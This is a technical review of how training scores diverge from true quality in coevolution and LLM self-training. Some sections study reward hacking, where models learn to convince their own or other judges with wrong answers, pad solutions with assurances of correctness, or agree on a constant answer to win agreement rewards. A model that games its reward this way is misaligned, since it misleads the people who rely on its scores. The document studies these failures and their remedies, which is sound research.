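In the number game the higher number always wins, and Lean accepts only valid proofs. Selection can still go wrong because of which contests take place, but the result of each contest is correct. Results can be wrong when a trained model judges answers, or when a model writes the answer key for its own problems. For example, a solver can earn full marks for answering 15 when the correct answer is 14.

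A trained model in this role is called a judge. If a judge makes random mistakes, scores become noisier, much as they do with small samples of opponents, and more verdicts reduce the noise. Systematic mistakes are worse because more verdicts from the same judge repeat them. For example, if a judge accepts any answer that sounds confident, training will favor answers that sound confident. The judge may also change during training, especially if it shares its weights with the candidate. Their outputs can then agree more often while both become less accurate.

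The usual protection is grounding, which means tying the training score to something outside the evolving system, such as known answers or the result of running a program.

### Fitness predictors

Schmidt and Lipson (2008), in *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*, built an early system whose evaluators could be wrong. The system performed symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of data points. A formula's exact fitness depends on its error over all the points, and calculating this for every formula in every generation takes a lot of computation. To reduce that computation, they evolved fitness predictors alongside the formulas. Each predictor was a small subset of the data, and the program scored formulas by their error on that subset alone.

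A poorly chosen subset of the data gives wrong verdicts. Suppose the data follow y = x² and a predictor contains only the points at x = 0 and x = 1. The formula y = x fits both points exactly, so it scores as well as y = x².

To keep the predictors accurate, the program computed the exact fitness of a small group of formulas, called trainers. A predictor's fitness depended on how closely it matched these exact values. From time to time, the program added the formula on which the current predictors disagreed most as a new trainer. This directed exact evaluations to the formulas with the least certain predictions and kept the predictors adapting to the population. The method could miss a formula that all the predictors misjudge in the same way, because they wouldn't disagree about it.

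The method also needs some way to compute exact fitness, even a slow one. Designers often use language models as judges because they have no way to compute it.

### A judge that never sees the answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a language model trains on its own verdicts. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

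1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Training made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same problem.

After two rounds, Zhou compared the verdicts with the known answers, which had played no part in training. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,319 new problems, with the second column averaged over three runs:

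| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

After training, the judge could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. Zhou measures this by discrimination, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In one run, discrimination fell from 0.313 to 0.059. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

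Greater leniency in the judge doesn't fully explain this, because the original judge also accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers (89%, up from 65%) on a sample of 128 problems. These answers were tidy and shorter on average, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method but rewarded answers that matched the known ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between verdicts and accuracy hardly changed, so the reward from the judge seems to have caused the problem.

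The possible size of the gap depends on how often the model is right. If a is the accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and c the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)w − ac

With an accuracy a of 0.2, the gap can reach 0.8. Zhou presents the upper limit of 1 − a as a falsifiable prediction, but this prediction could hardly fail, because a judge can accept at most 100% of answers.

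Accuracy was also low partly because Zhou had the models answer in a fixed format with their usual reasoning switched off. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model started at about 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and its gap after training was only 9 points. So the effect matters most for problems near the limit of a model's ability. On recent programming problems, a smaller model that reasoned normally solved 30% and overestimated its success by 27.5 points, even before training on verdicts.

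The effect doesn't always appear, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma, a model from another company, the judge's pass rate rose in only three of five runs.

### More judges, and judges that solve the problem first

An obvious remedy is to ask a different judge. Zhou had several models mark the wrong answers from one of the runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
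|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The model had trained only against its own verdicts, but its wrong answers became more convincing to all the others. The panel was stricter than any of its members but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

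Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share that a judge outside the panel accepted from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and combining their votes can't correct a mistake they all make.

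Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's did help. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer and reject the model's if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. When this judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though accuracy stayed about the same.

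Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if it can solve the problem. Zhou also had judges choose among 16 programs for each programming problem and compared how often they accepted their choice with how often it was correct. Committing first reduced the gap between these rates from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The judge could solve 93% of the school problems by itself, so a designer could have used its answers directly.

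Part of the improvement may also come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had a limit of 256.

### Reward rising while accuracy collapses

A judge's verdicts can be useful at first and misleading later. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, but they let it write out its reasoning. The current version of the model served as its own judge. It read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

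Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training on known answers. But after much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Keeping the judge fixed doesn't remove this risk, because the candidate can still learn the judge's weaknesses. Early in training, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as a judge that changed with the model, but with two other frozen judges, accuracy peaked and then began to fall. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

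Giving the judge a few correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts provided them for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithmic reward may also help explain why so few grounded problems were enough. If the judge gives every answer to a problem a 99% chance of being correct, each answer earns about −0.01, so training can't favor one over another. On a grounded problem, where the judge is given the correct answer, it might give a wrong answer a 0.1% chance, which earns −6.9. So once the judge accepts almost everything, the few grounded problems could provide most of the training signal. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation, and they gave the judge correct answers only for school mathematics.

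### Majority votes as an answer key

In R-Zero, one model writes problems for another to solve, with no known answers and no separate judge. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The solver then earns a reward for matching that answer.

Suppose the correct answer is 14. Of ten attempts, five give 15, three give 14 and two give something else. The most common answer, 15, becomes the key, so training rewards the five wrong attempts and makes 15 more likely next time, and a later vote may be unanimous but still wrong. The test maker also gets the highest reward for this problem because exactly half the attempts match the key, so its reward favors problems on which the vote is uncertain.

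In R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025), the accuracy of these answer keys fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Benchmark scores still rose at first, so training can tolerate many false labels if most are right. But the falling accuracy is worrying because the solver supplied the answers, and the problems were getting harder for it.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small amount of human data. They took 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers, or about 2,300 and 11,600 examples. The test maker saw up to five of these whenever it wrote a problem, and the solver trained on a mixture of human and generated problems. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

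| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All the human data, without self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples also kept the problems from deteriorating. R-Zero's score for varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, and then its problems became extremely long. With the human examples, both length and variety stayed stable.

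It is less clear why the scores improved. Yu and colleagues also changed how the solver's problems were chosen and gave the test maker some initial training. They didn't compare their system with a solver trained only on the same few thousand human examples, so some of the gain may not come from better self-play. They also didn't report whether the majority votes became more accurate.

### Filtering problems or correcting rewards

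Grounding can apply to the problems that enter training, to the rewards, or to both. *Survive or Collapse* separates these in experiments where the solver predicts a program's output. They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It depended either on the true output or on agreement, meaning the share of the solver's 16 answers that matched the one being scored.
- **The test maker's reward.** It was higher when the solver failed more often, with failure measured against either the true output or the output that the test maker had claimed.
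- **The filter.** When it was on, a Python program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, almost anything readable could enter.

The experiments used both Python and a tiny invented language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. These are the final accuracies:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Test maker's reward | Python | Invented language |
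|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

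With the filter on, training didn't collapse under any of the rewards tested. In Python with the filter off, it always collapsed, even when the reward was based on the true output, because the test maker wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which left no stable answer to learn. Programs in the invented language couldn't have unstable outputs, and solvers rewarded for the true output there stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter.

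The agreement reward failed in both languages for a different reason. If a solver answered 0 to every problem, all 16 answers would match and earn the full reward. Without the filter, agreement in Python reached almost 100% within about 200 steps while accuracy fell to almost zero.

The filter doesn't remove this incentive, since answering 0 to everything would get a full score on valid programs too. It seems to make such a consensus harder to reach, at least over the few hundred steps the runs lasted. The filter is also a form of grounding, because it relies on running the programs, so the result doesn't show that models can do without an outside check.

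Grounding only the test maker's reward can even speed up a collapse. In Python without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreeing on an answer, correct or not, collapsed sooner when the test maker's reward used true outputs than when it used claimed ones. The proposed explanation is that a grounded test maker writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed. In the invented language, the run with the grounded test maker finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

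Another experiment let through a fixed share of the programs that the filter would have rejected. At 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at 20% but collapsed to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average of several tasks still looked normal at 40%, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

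The exact thresholds are uncertain. Final accuracy was 0.668 when 5% of the rejected programs got through from the start, but accuracy at step 500 was 0.481 when the leak began after 150 clean steps. A later leak should probably do less harm, so the difference suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

### Code and tests that train each other

Programming offers another way to check answers, because a computer can run any program on any test. A unit test gives a program an input and compares the program's output with the expected output. If a model writes the test, the model may get the expected output wrong, and a correct program will then fail.

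Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by using known tests. Their system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. Programs earn rewards only for passing known tests, and those that pass all of them count as correct. The system then scores each generated test as follows:

- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
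- If any correct program fails the test, its penalty is the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose there are four correct programs and twelve wrong ones. A test earns 9 if all four correct programs pass it and nine wrong ones fail it. It earns 0 if every program passes it, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests. However, the known tests must be thorough, or a wrong program may count as correct and a bad test may earn a reward.

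Using one model to write both programs and tests creates another risk if the model can see the program it is testing. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that it could write easy tests that its own programs will pass. They therefore use two models with opposite goals. The test model reads each program and gets more reward when its tests expose faults, while the other model gets more reward when its programs pass.

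Even with separate models for programs and tests, a test with the wrong expected output would make a correct program fail. Code-A1 avoids this by running every test on a known correct solution and replacing any wrong expected output with the solution's output before testing the program. Half of the test model's reward depends on writing valid tests with correct expected outputs. Code-A1 matched or exceeded the results of training on human-written tests, but it needed a reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems.

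### When agreement tracks correctness

Without known tests or solutions, a system can still run many generated programs on many generated tests and look for agreement. CURE's theory gives a condition for this to work. Let t be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so it passes a share t of the tests. A wrong program passes a share ta + (1 − t)b. The correct program is therefore ahead on average if

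t(1 − a) > (1 − t)b

The condition can hold even when most tests are wrong. If 15% of tests are correct and wrong programs pass 60% of those, a correct program still passes more tests than the wrong ones as long as they pass fewer than about 7% of the wrong tests. Wrong programs may well stay below that rate when mistakes are varied, because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if its output matches the wrong output the test specifies.

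The condition fails when programs and tests share mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the numbers up to n, but the model often writes programs and tests that leave out n. Many wrong programs will then pass many wrong tests. The formula also treats programs and tests as independent samples, which is doubtful when the same model writes both.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, use agreement to improve programs and tests without training the model at all. The model writes 16 of each for a problem. To reduce false verdicts at the start, it works out each test's expected output four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three results match. Up to five rounds follow:

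1. New programs replace those that fail every test.
2. The model rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass, since a few programs may share its mistake.
3. It repairs programs that fail the most widely passed test, ignoring tests that all of them pass.
4. New tests replace those that every program passes or every program fails.

The system then picks the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new inputs and prefers the largest group with matching outputs.

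For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. The system picked a correct program for 33.2% of problems, up from 22.1% and slightly above the 32.9% for a model trained with CURE on 4,500 problems with known tests. These gains are good evidence that agreement can identify better programs.

Accurate tests aren't necessarily demanding, though. The tests were most accurate on the hardest benchmark, at 85%, but the system picked a correct program for only 16.8% of that benchmark's problems. Keeping only tests on which repeated attempts agree may favor inputs whose correct outputs are easy to work out. Hu and colleagues also expect little or no steady gain if the model is too weak, because passing more tests then no longer indicates a better program, or if it is very strong, because there is little left to improve.

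*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a model on agreement between its own programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and a selection rule picks the programs that are probably correct. One rule groups programs that pass and fail the same tests, then favors large groups that pass many tests. Selected programs earn a reward, and so does any test that a selected program passes. The test earns a bonus if slightly altered copies of that program fail it, which discourages tests that accept everything.

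These are the average programming scores for three models:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Programs only, scored by the model's untrained tests | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder without labels, range over four selection rules | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
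| Known solutions and tests throughout | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

All twelve combinations of model and selection rule improved on the starting model without any labels. Training only the program writer didn't help, so the tests had to improve as well. The tests also had to tell programs apart. In the version with ten labelled problems, removing the bonus for this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.2 to 35.3.

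Part of this success comes from choosing suitable problems. Fan and colleagues kept only problems where the programs and tests produced sufficiently varied results, which helps avoid a loss of gradient. This left about 1,000 to 1,400 of the original 5,000 problems.

The selection rules also became less reliable during some runs, because the model changed and the rules' assumptions about the quality of programs and tests no longer held. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift. To correct it, they use ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before every training step, the system tries 80 settings of its selection rule on these problems and keeps the one that picks correct programs most often.

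With this recalibration, scores came close to those from training on known solutions and tests. The exact benefit is hard to judge because the runs seem to vary by a few points. With the largest model, one fixed selection rule scored 39.8 without labels but 37.1 when the same ten problems were added to its training.

The runs also lasted only 150 steps. For a while, Rentschler and Roberts's model also did as well as one trained on known answers, and its accuracy collapsed only when they trained it for much longer.

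## Measuring the gap when objective fitness can be computed

Zhou compared two averages, the share of answers that the judge accepted and the share that were correct. This can show that a judge is too generous, but selection depends on whether better candidates score higher than worse ones. A judge that gave every candidate 0.3 too much would produce a large gap between the averages and still rank the candidates correctly. When an experimenter can compute objective fitness, its correlation with the judge's scores comes closer to measuring how well the judge ranks candidates.

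### Objective fitness correlation

De Jong (2007), in *Objective fitness correlation*, introduced a measure of how accurately a coevolutionary algorithm evaluates its candidates. The objective fitness correlation (OFC) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between subjective and objective fitness across a population at one moment. If candidate i has objective fitness oᵢ and subjective fitness sᵢ, and ō and s̄ are the population averages, then

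OFC = Σ(oᵢ − ō)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(oᵢ − ō)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

De Jong bases objective fitness on the solution concept, so the same subjective scores can have a high objective fitness correlation (OFC) if the designer wants the best average result and a low one if the designer wants the best worst case.

Suppose four candidates have objective fitness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three sets of tests give them these scores:

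| Scores, from the worst candidate to the best | OFC |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.95 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | undefined |

In the first row, the objective values differ from their average by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the scores differ from their own average by −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The products of these differences add up to 0.2, and the squares add up to 0.2 and 0.25, so the OFC is 0.2/√(0.2 × 0.25), or about 0.89. In the second row, selection favors the worst candidate. In the third row, the scores are all equal, which is called loss of gradient, so the formula divides zero by zero.

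The OFC measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, so it can be below 1 even when the scores rank every candidate correctly. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1 put all four candidates in the right order, but their OFC is 0.78, lower than in the first row, where two pairs are tied. If the program selects by rank, a rank correlation would suit it better.

De Jong applied the measure to three ways of evaluating candidates. The OFC varied substantially over time and was high in periods when the algorithm raised the objective quality of its candidates, as one would expect if accurate scores drive improvement. But the stage of the run could explain part of this match, since diverse early populations tend to make both a high correlation and quick improvement more likely.

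### The majority-function problem

Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, report the first use of the OFC on what they call a real problem. They chose one small enough to run every candidate on every test. Each candidate is a rule for updating nine cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of two neighbors on each side. Applied repeatedly, the rule should turn every cell to 1 if most started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. The tests are the 2⁹ = 512 possible starting patterns.

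In the coevolutionary runs, 100 rules evolved alongside 64 patterns, an eighth of the 512 in total. A rule's objective fitness was the share of all 512 patterns it handled correctly. In a comparison experiment, only the rules evolved, and the program tested them on all 512 patterns every generation. Each experiment had ten runs of 200 generations.

Yo and de Jong compared four ways of scoring the rules:

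- **Average score** is the share of the 64 patterns that a rule solves.
- **Weighted score** gives more credit for patterns that few rules solve.
- **Average informativeness** is 0.7 times the average score plus 0.3 times a measure of how well the individual tells members of the other population apart.
- **Weighted informativeness** is the same, except that a distinction counts for more if few others make it.

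They scored the patterns in the same four ways, giving them credit for defeating rules. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 came partly from pilot experiments and partly from the observation that average scores were usually lower than scores for distinctions.

Weighted informativeness did best on both objective fitness and OFC, and the plain average score did worst. For the same number of contests, all four coevolutionary methods found better rules than full testing, especially early on. Per generation, weighted informativeness improved about as fast as full testing while using an eighth as many contests, and the other three methods improved more slowly.

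The OFC started high in every coevolutionary experiment and then fell, and in individual runs it was sometimes negative. Yo and de Jong attribute the fall to the patterns, which start as a random sample of all 512 and so represent the full set fairly well, but become less representative as they evolve.

The reported p-values, some as low as 10⁻⁸¹, greatly exaggerate the certainty of these rankings. Yo and de Jong averaged the ten runs and then compared two methods generation by generation, treating each generation as independent evidence. But each population closely resembles the one before it, so the only independent samples are the ten runs of each method.

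The informativeness formulas also have an odd consequence. A rule that solves all 64 patterns doesn't tell any of them apart, so it gets the lowest possible score for distinctions. If another rule in the population solves exactly half, which is the most informative result, then under average informativeness a rule that solves 48 patterns scores

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.75

while the rule that solves all 64 scores only 0.70. This can only cause trouble among rules that solve most of the current patterns, which may be uncommon because the patterns evolve to be hard.

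With 11 cells (2,048 patterns), the two informativeness methods differed from the other two in OFC, but the plain average, the weighted score and average informativeness did not differ significantly in objective fitness. So a method can evaluate candidates more accurately without producing noticeably better ones.

The results changed more on another problem, where candidates were programs meant to detect whether an odd number of six inputs were on. Full testing beat all four coevolutionary methods. Weighted informativeness was still the best of the four, but the OFC showed no clear pattern. Yo and de Jong suggest that the settings suited ordinary evolution better, and that the programs started small and grew, so the first population was not a random sample of possible programs.

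### Comparing the whole search space

The OFC covers only the candidates currently in the population. Richter instead compares the two kinds of fitness for every possible candidate. He treats each kind as a landscape whose height at each point is the fitness of the candidate there. The objective landscape stays fixed, but the subjective one changes as the opponents evolve, because it gives the score each candidate would get against the current opponents. Richter calls these landscapes codynamic because each population reshapes the other's.

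In one of his number games, a candidate is any number x, and its objective fitness is

f_obj(x) = 1/2 + x/(1 + x²)

The objective fitness function peaks at 1 when x = 1, has a minimum of 0 at x = −1, and levels off toward 0.5 as x moves far in either direction. Each population had 24 members, and each member's score was the share of 12 sampled opponents with lower objective fitness.

At the start of a run, the opponents are varied and the subjective landscape roughly resembles the objective one. Within a few generations, the region where candidates score above 0 shrinks to the area around the peak. Suppose every opponent has reached an objective fitness of at least 0.9. Then only candidates between x = 0.5 and x = 2 can beat any of them, and all others score 0. The valley disappears from the subjective landscape because a candidate there scores the same as one at x = 0, which is halfway up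 the peak.

Richter measured the difference between the subjective and objective landscapes in three ways over 100 runs. One was the ordinary geometric distance between them, and the other two treated the landscapes as probability distributions. All three gave broadly similar results, which stopped changing after a certain number of generations. Unlike the OFC, the geometric distance counts an error that is the same for every candidate, so it can be large even when the ranking is perfect.

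The distance between the subjective and objective landscapes was often larger when both populations were looking for the peak than when one was looking for the peak and the other for the valley. However, the subjective landscape with the smaller error can be the less useful one. When both populations climb, the subjective landscape is wrong almost everywhere but still has a slope near the peak, where the candidates are. When they head in opposite directions, they soon separate, and every member of the low population then has lower objective fitness than every member of the high one. Every member fully achieves its aim against the other population, so all members of a population have the same subjective fitness and selection has no basis for choosing among them. Richter calls it tempting to assume that closer landscapes mean better performance, but leaves the question to future experiments.

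### Negotiating prompts and a frozen panel

In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (October 2026) separated the two kinds of fitness for language models. They evolved 12 prompts that told the same model how to negotiate over three items. A prompt's subjective fitness was its average score against five others in the current population. Its reference performance, which played no part in selection, was its average score against a frozen panel of six starting prompts.

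In each of 40 generations, the program added two new prompts and removed two, with low-ranked ones most likely to go. To make a new prompt, it combined an existing prompt with examples of how a successful rival, the donor, had negotiated. There were three runs for each of three ways of doing this:

| How the new prompt used the donor's replies | Panel average at the start | At the end | Runs that beat the best starting prompt |
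|---|---|---|---|
| A model rewrote the whole prompt | 0.66 | 0.738 | 0 of 3 |
| A model turned them into short rules and added these | 0.65 | 0.850 | 3 of 3 |
| The program pasted them in directly | 0.65 | 0.835 | 3 of 3 |

All three averages rose, but an average can rise just because the program removes the worst prompts. If four prompts score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, replacing the bottom two with copies of the top two raises the average from 0.65 to 0.75 without improving any prompt. Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as progress only if its final average beat the score of the best starting prompt, 0.771. With full rewriting, new prompts scored 0.001 lower on average than the prompts they came from, so the rise in the first row seems to come from removing the worst prompts.

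The 12 starting prompts were the same in every run, but each played only six panel games per run, and the best score among them ranged from 0.737 to 0.880. Chong and colleagues therefore set that threshold using the pooled games from all nine runs, which gave 54 per prompt.

They recorded both kinds of fitness but don't report the correlation between them. Their theory does show why it matters, though. If the population has N members and the program removes k per generation, with a chance of removal proportional to rank, elimination raises the panel average by about

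(k/N) × 2/(N + 1) × C

Here C measures how strongly good ranks go with good panel scores. It equals the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. With 12 prompts, two removals, a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in panel scores, the gain is about 0.008 per generation. Halving either the correlation or the standard deviation of the panel scores halves the gain, so a high OFC helps only if the candidates still differ in quality. In the runs that added material to prompts, between five and ten of the 12 final prompts were copies of another prompt.

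The panel is also a narrow test. It shows that later prompts negotiate better against six early ones, which is a form of historical progress, but it doesn't show how they would do against a new style of negotiation.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) used a broader outside check, a fixed set of theorems that played no part in selection. The agents evolved against a benchmark that became harder over time. The starting agent proved 12.7% of the fixed theorems, and the best agent of generation 15 proved 45.1%. But one high-scoring agent from generation 9 proved only 11.9%, less than the starting agent.

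The best agent evolved on an unchanging benchmark proved 32.0% of the fixed theorems. The comparison favors the coevolving run because its result is the best of nine agents tested on those theorems, while the unchanging benchmark's result is the best of two.

### Cost, spread and errors at the top

Computing the OFC requires an objective measure of fitness, and coevolution is usually used because there isn't one. It can also take more computation than the search itself. In the majority-function experiments, each generation of coevolution needed 100 × 64 = 6,400 contests, while finding the objective fitness of every rule took 51,200. A designer with enough computing power for that could select on objective fitness instead. The OFC is therefore mainly useful for comparing methods on small problems before using them on large ones, but the odd-number problem shows that the results may not carry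 over.

The OFC also depends on how much the candidates differ in objective fitness. Suppose each score is the objective fitness plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the candidates' objective fitness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the OFC is about 0.89. If the candidates converge and their standard deviation falls to 0.02, the OFC drops to about 0.37, even though the scoring is as accurate as before. Some of the decline that Yo and de Jong observed may have come from candidates converging rather than from unrepresentative tests.

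With few candidates, a correlation is hard to generalize from. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.11 between three-game scores and scores from 20 to 40 games in their capture-the-flag experiments. The p-value of 0.69 implies that they compared only about 15 strategies, so the long-run correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. (Longer scores against the same opponents also aren't objective fitness, so this figure reflects noise rather than the choice of opponents.)

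A high OFC can hide errors among the best candidates, the ones that selection multiplies. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a judge scores every answer correctly except that it reverses the order of the top tenth. The correlation is 0.998, but the answer with the highest score has a true quality of only 0.9. If the judge instead reverses the bottom nine tenths and scores the top tenth correctly, the correlation is −0.46, yet the highest-scoring answer is the best.

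*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these two kinds of error in language model training. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so errors in the highest scores cause most of the harm. When these scores are wrong, results can look acceptable early in training and then collapse as the model moves further from its starting point.

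Their experiments give this some support. They trained models on scores from lists of grading criteria, and refined the lists by having a model compare pairs of answers. On one set of general prompts, the trained model beat a reference model 36.8% of the time when the lists were refined using a pair of great answers, and 33.5% when the pair was only good. On another set, the difference was only 0.3 points.

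Errors at the top matter more as the number of candidates grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, that correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and that the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one about 71% of the time. But the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers, because their scores vary more. The paper estimates the point at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

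n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

which is exp(1/0.5), or about 7 answers, in this case. Beyond roughly that point, generating more answers makes the chosen one less likely to be correct.

Researchers often evaluate learned judges by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs the judge ranks correctly. This metric has the same weakness as the OFC. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that it treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Versions of the metric that weight errors by harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

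## Detecting the gap when objective fitness cannot be computed

Without an objective measure, a researcher has nothing to compare the training scores with. Plotting the scores is little help. *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures* (Bader-Natal and Pollack, 2005) points out that the Red Queen effect can give very different runs identical curves. But a program can save its old candidates and tests and hold contests between generations that never competed during the run.

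### Every generation against every other

The basic tool is a generation table. Each row is a generation of one population, each column is a generation of the other, and each cell gives the result when the two meet. Researchers usually save only the best individual of each generation, its champion. The cells on the diagonal show contests between contemporaries, which is roughly what the training score measures. Two cells are comparable only if they share a row or a column, because otherwise both players differ.

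In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO) plots, which are based on half of this table, to study simulated pursuers and evaders. Each champion plays the other side's champions from its own generation and all earlier ones, and the shade of each cell shows the size of the victory.

Suppose that two populations, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors. In each generation, B switches to the move that beats A's last champion, and then A switches to the move that beats B's new one. These are A's results:

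| | B1 (rock) | B2 (scissors) | B3 (paper) | B4 (rock) | B5 (scissors) | B6 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (paper) | win | | | | | |
| A2 (rock) | draw | win | | | | |
| A3 (scissors) | loss | draw | win | | | |
| A4 (paper) | win | loss | draw | win | | |
| A5 (rock) | draw | win | loss | draw | win | |
| A6 (scissors) | loss | draw | win | loss | draw | win |

A's champion wins every contest on the diagonal, so its score against current opponents is always perfect. But its results against B1, in the first column, go from win to draw to loss and then repeat. Equal results also line up diagonally, and in a larger plot they would form diagonal stripes, which are the sign of a regular cycle.

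With steady progress, the first column might instead be loss, draw, win, win, win, win. Once A could beat an old opponent, it would keep winning against that opponent, usually by a growing margin. Forgetting would look like win, win, win, loss, loss, loss. Six generations are too few to tell forgetting from the start of a long cycle, and if the game involves luck, each cell needs several contests.

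Li and colleagues' test of R-Diverse solvers on problems from different rounds works on the same principle.

### Irregular stripes

Real plots rarely look like the ideal ones. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots in the literature, none of which had regular diagonal stripes. Eight showed progress, four were largely uniform, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles that they call tartan.

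The rectangles appear when neither champion changes its strategy for a while. Suppose both sides play rock from generation 50, then A switches to paper at generation 55 and B switches to scissors at generation 60. The plot will contain a block of draws measuring 5 by 10 generations.

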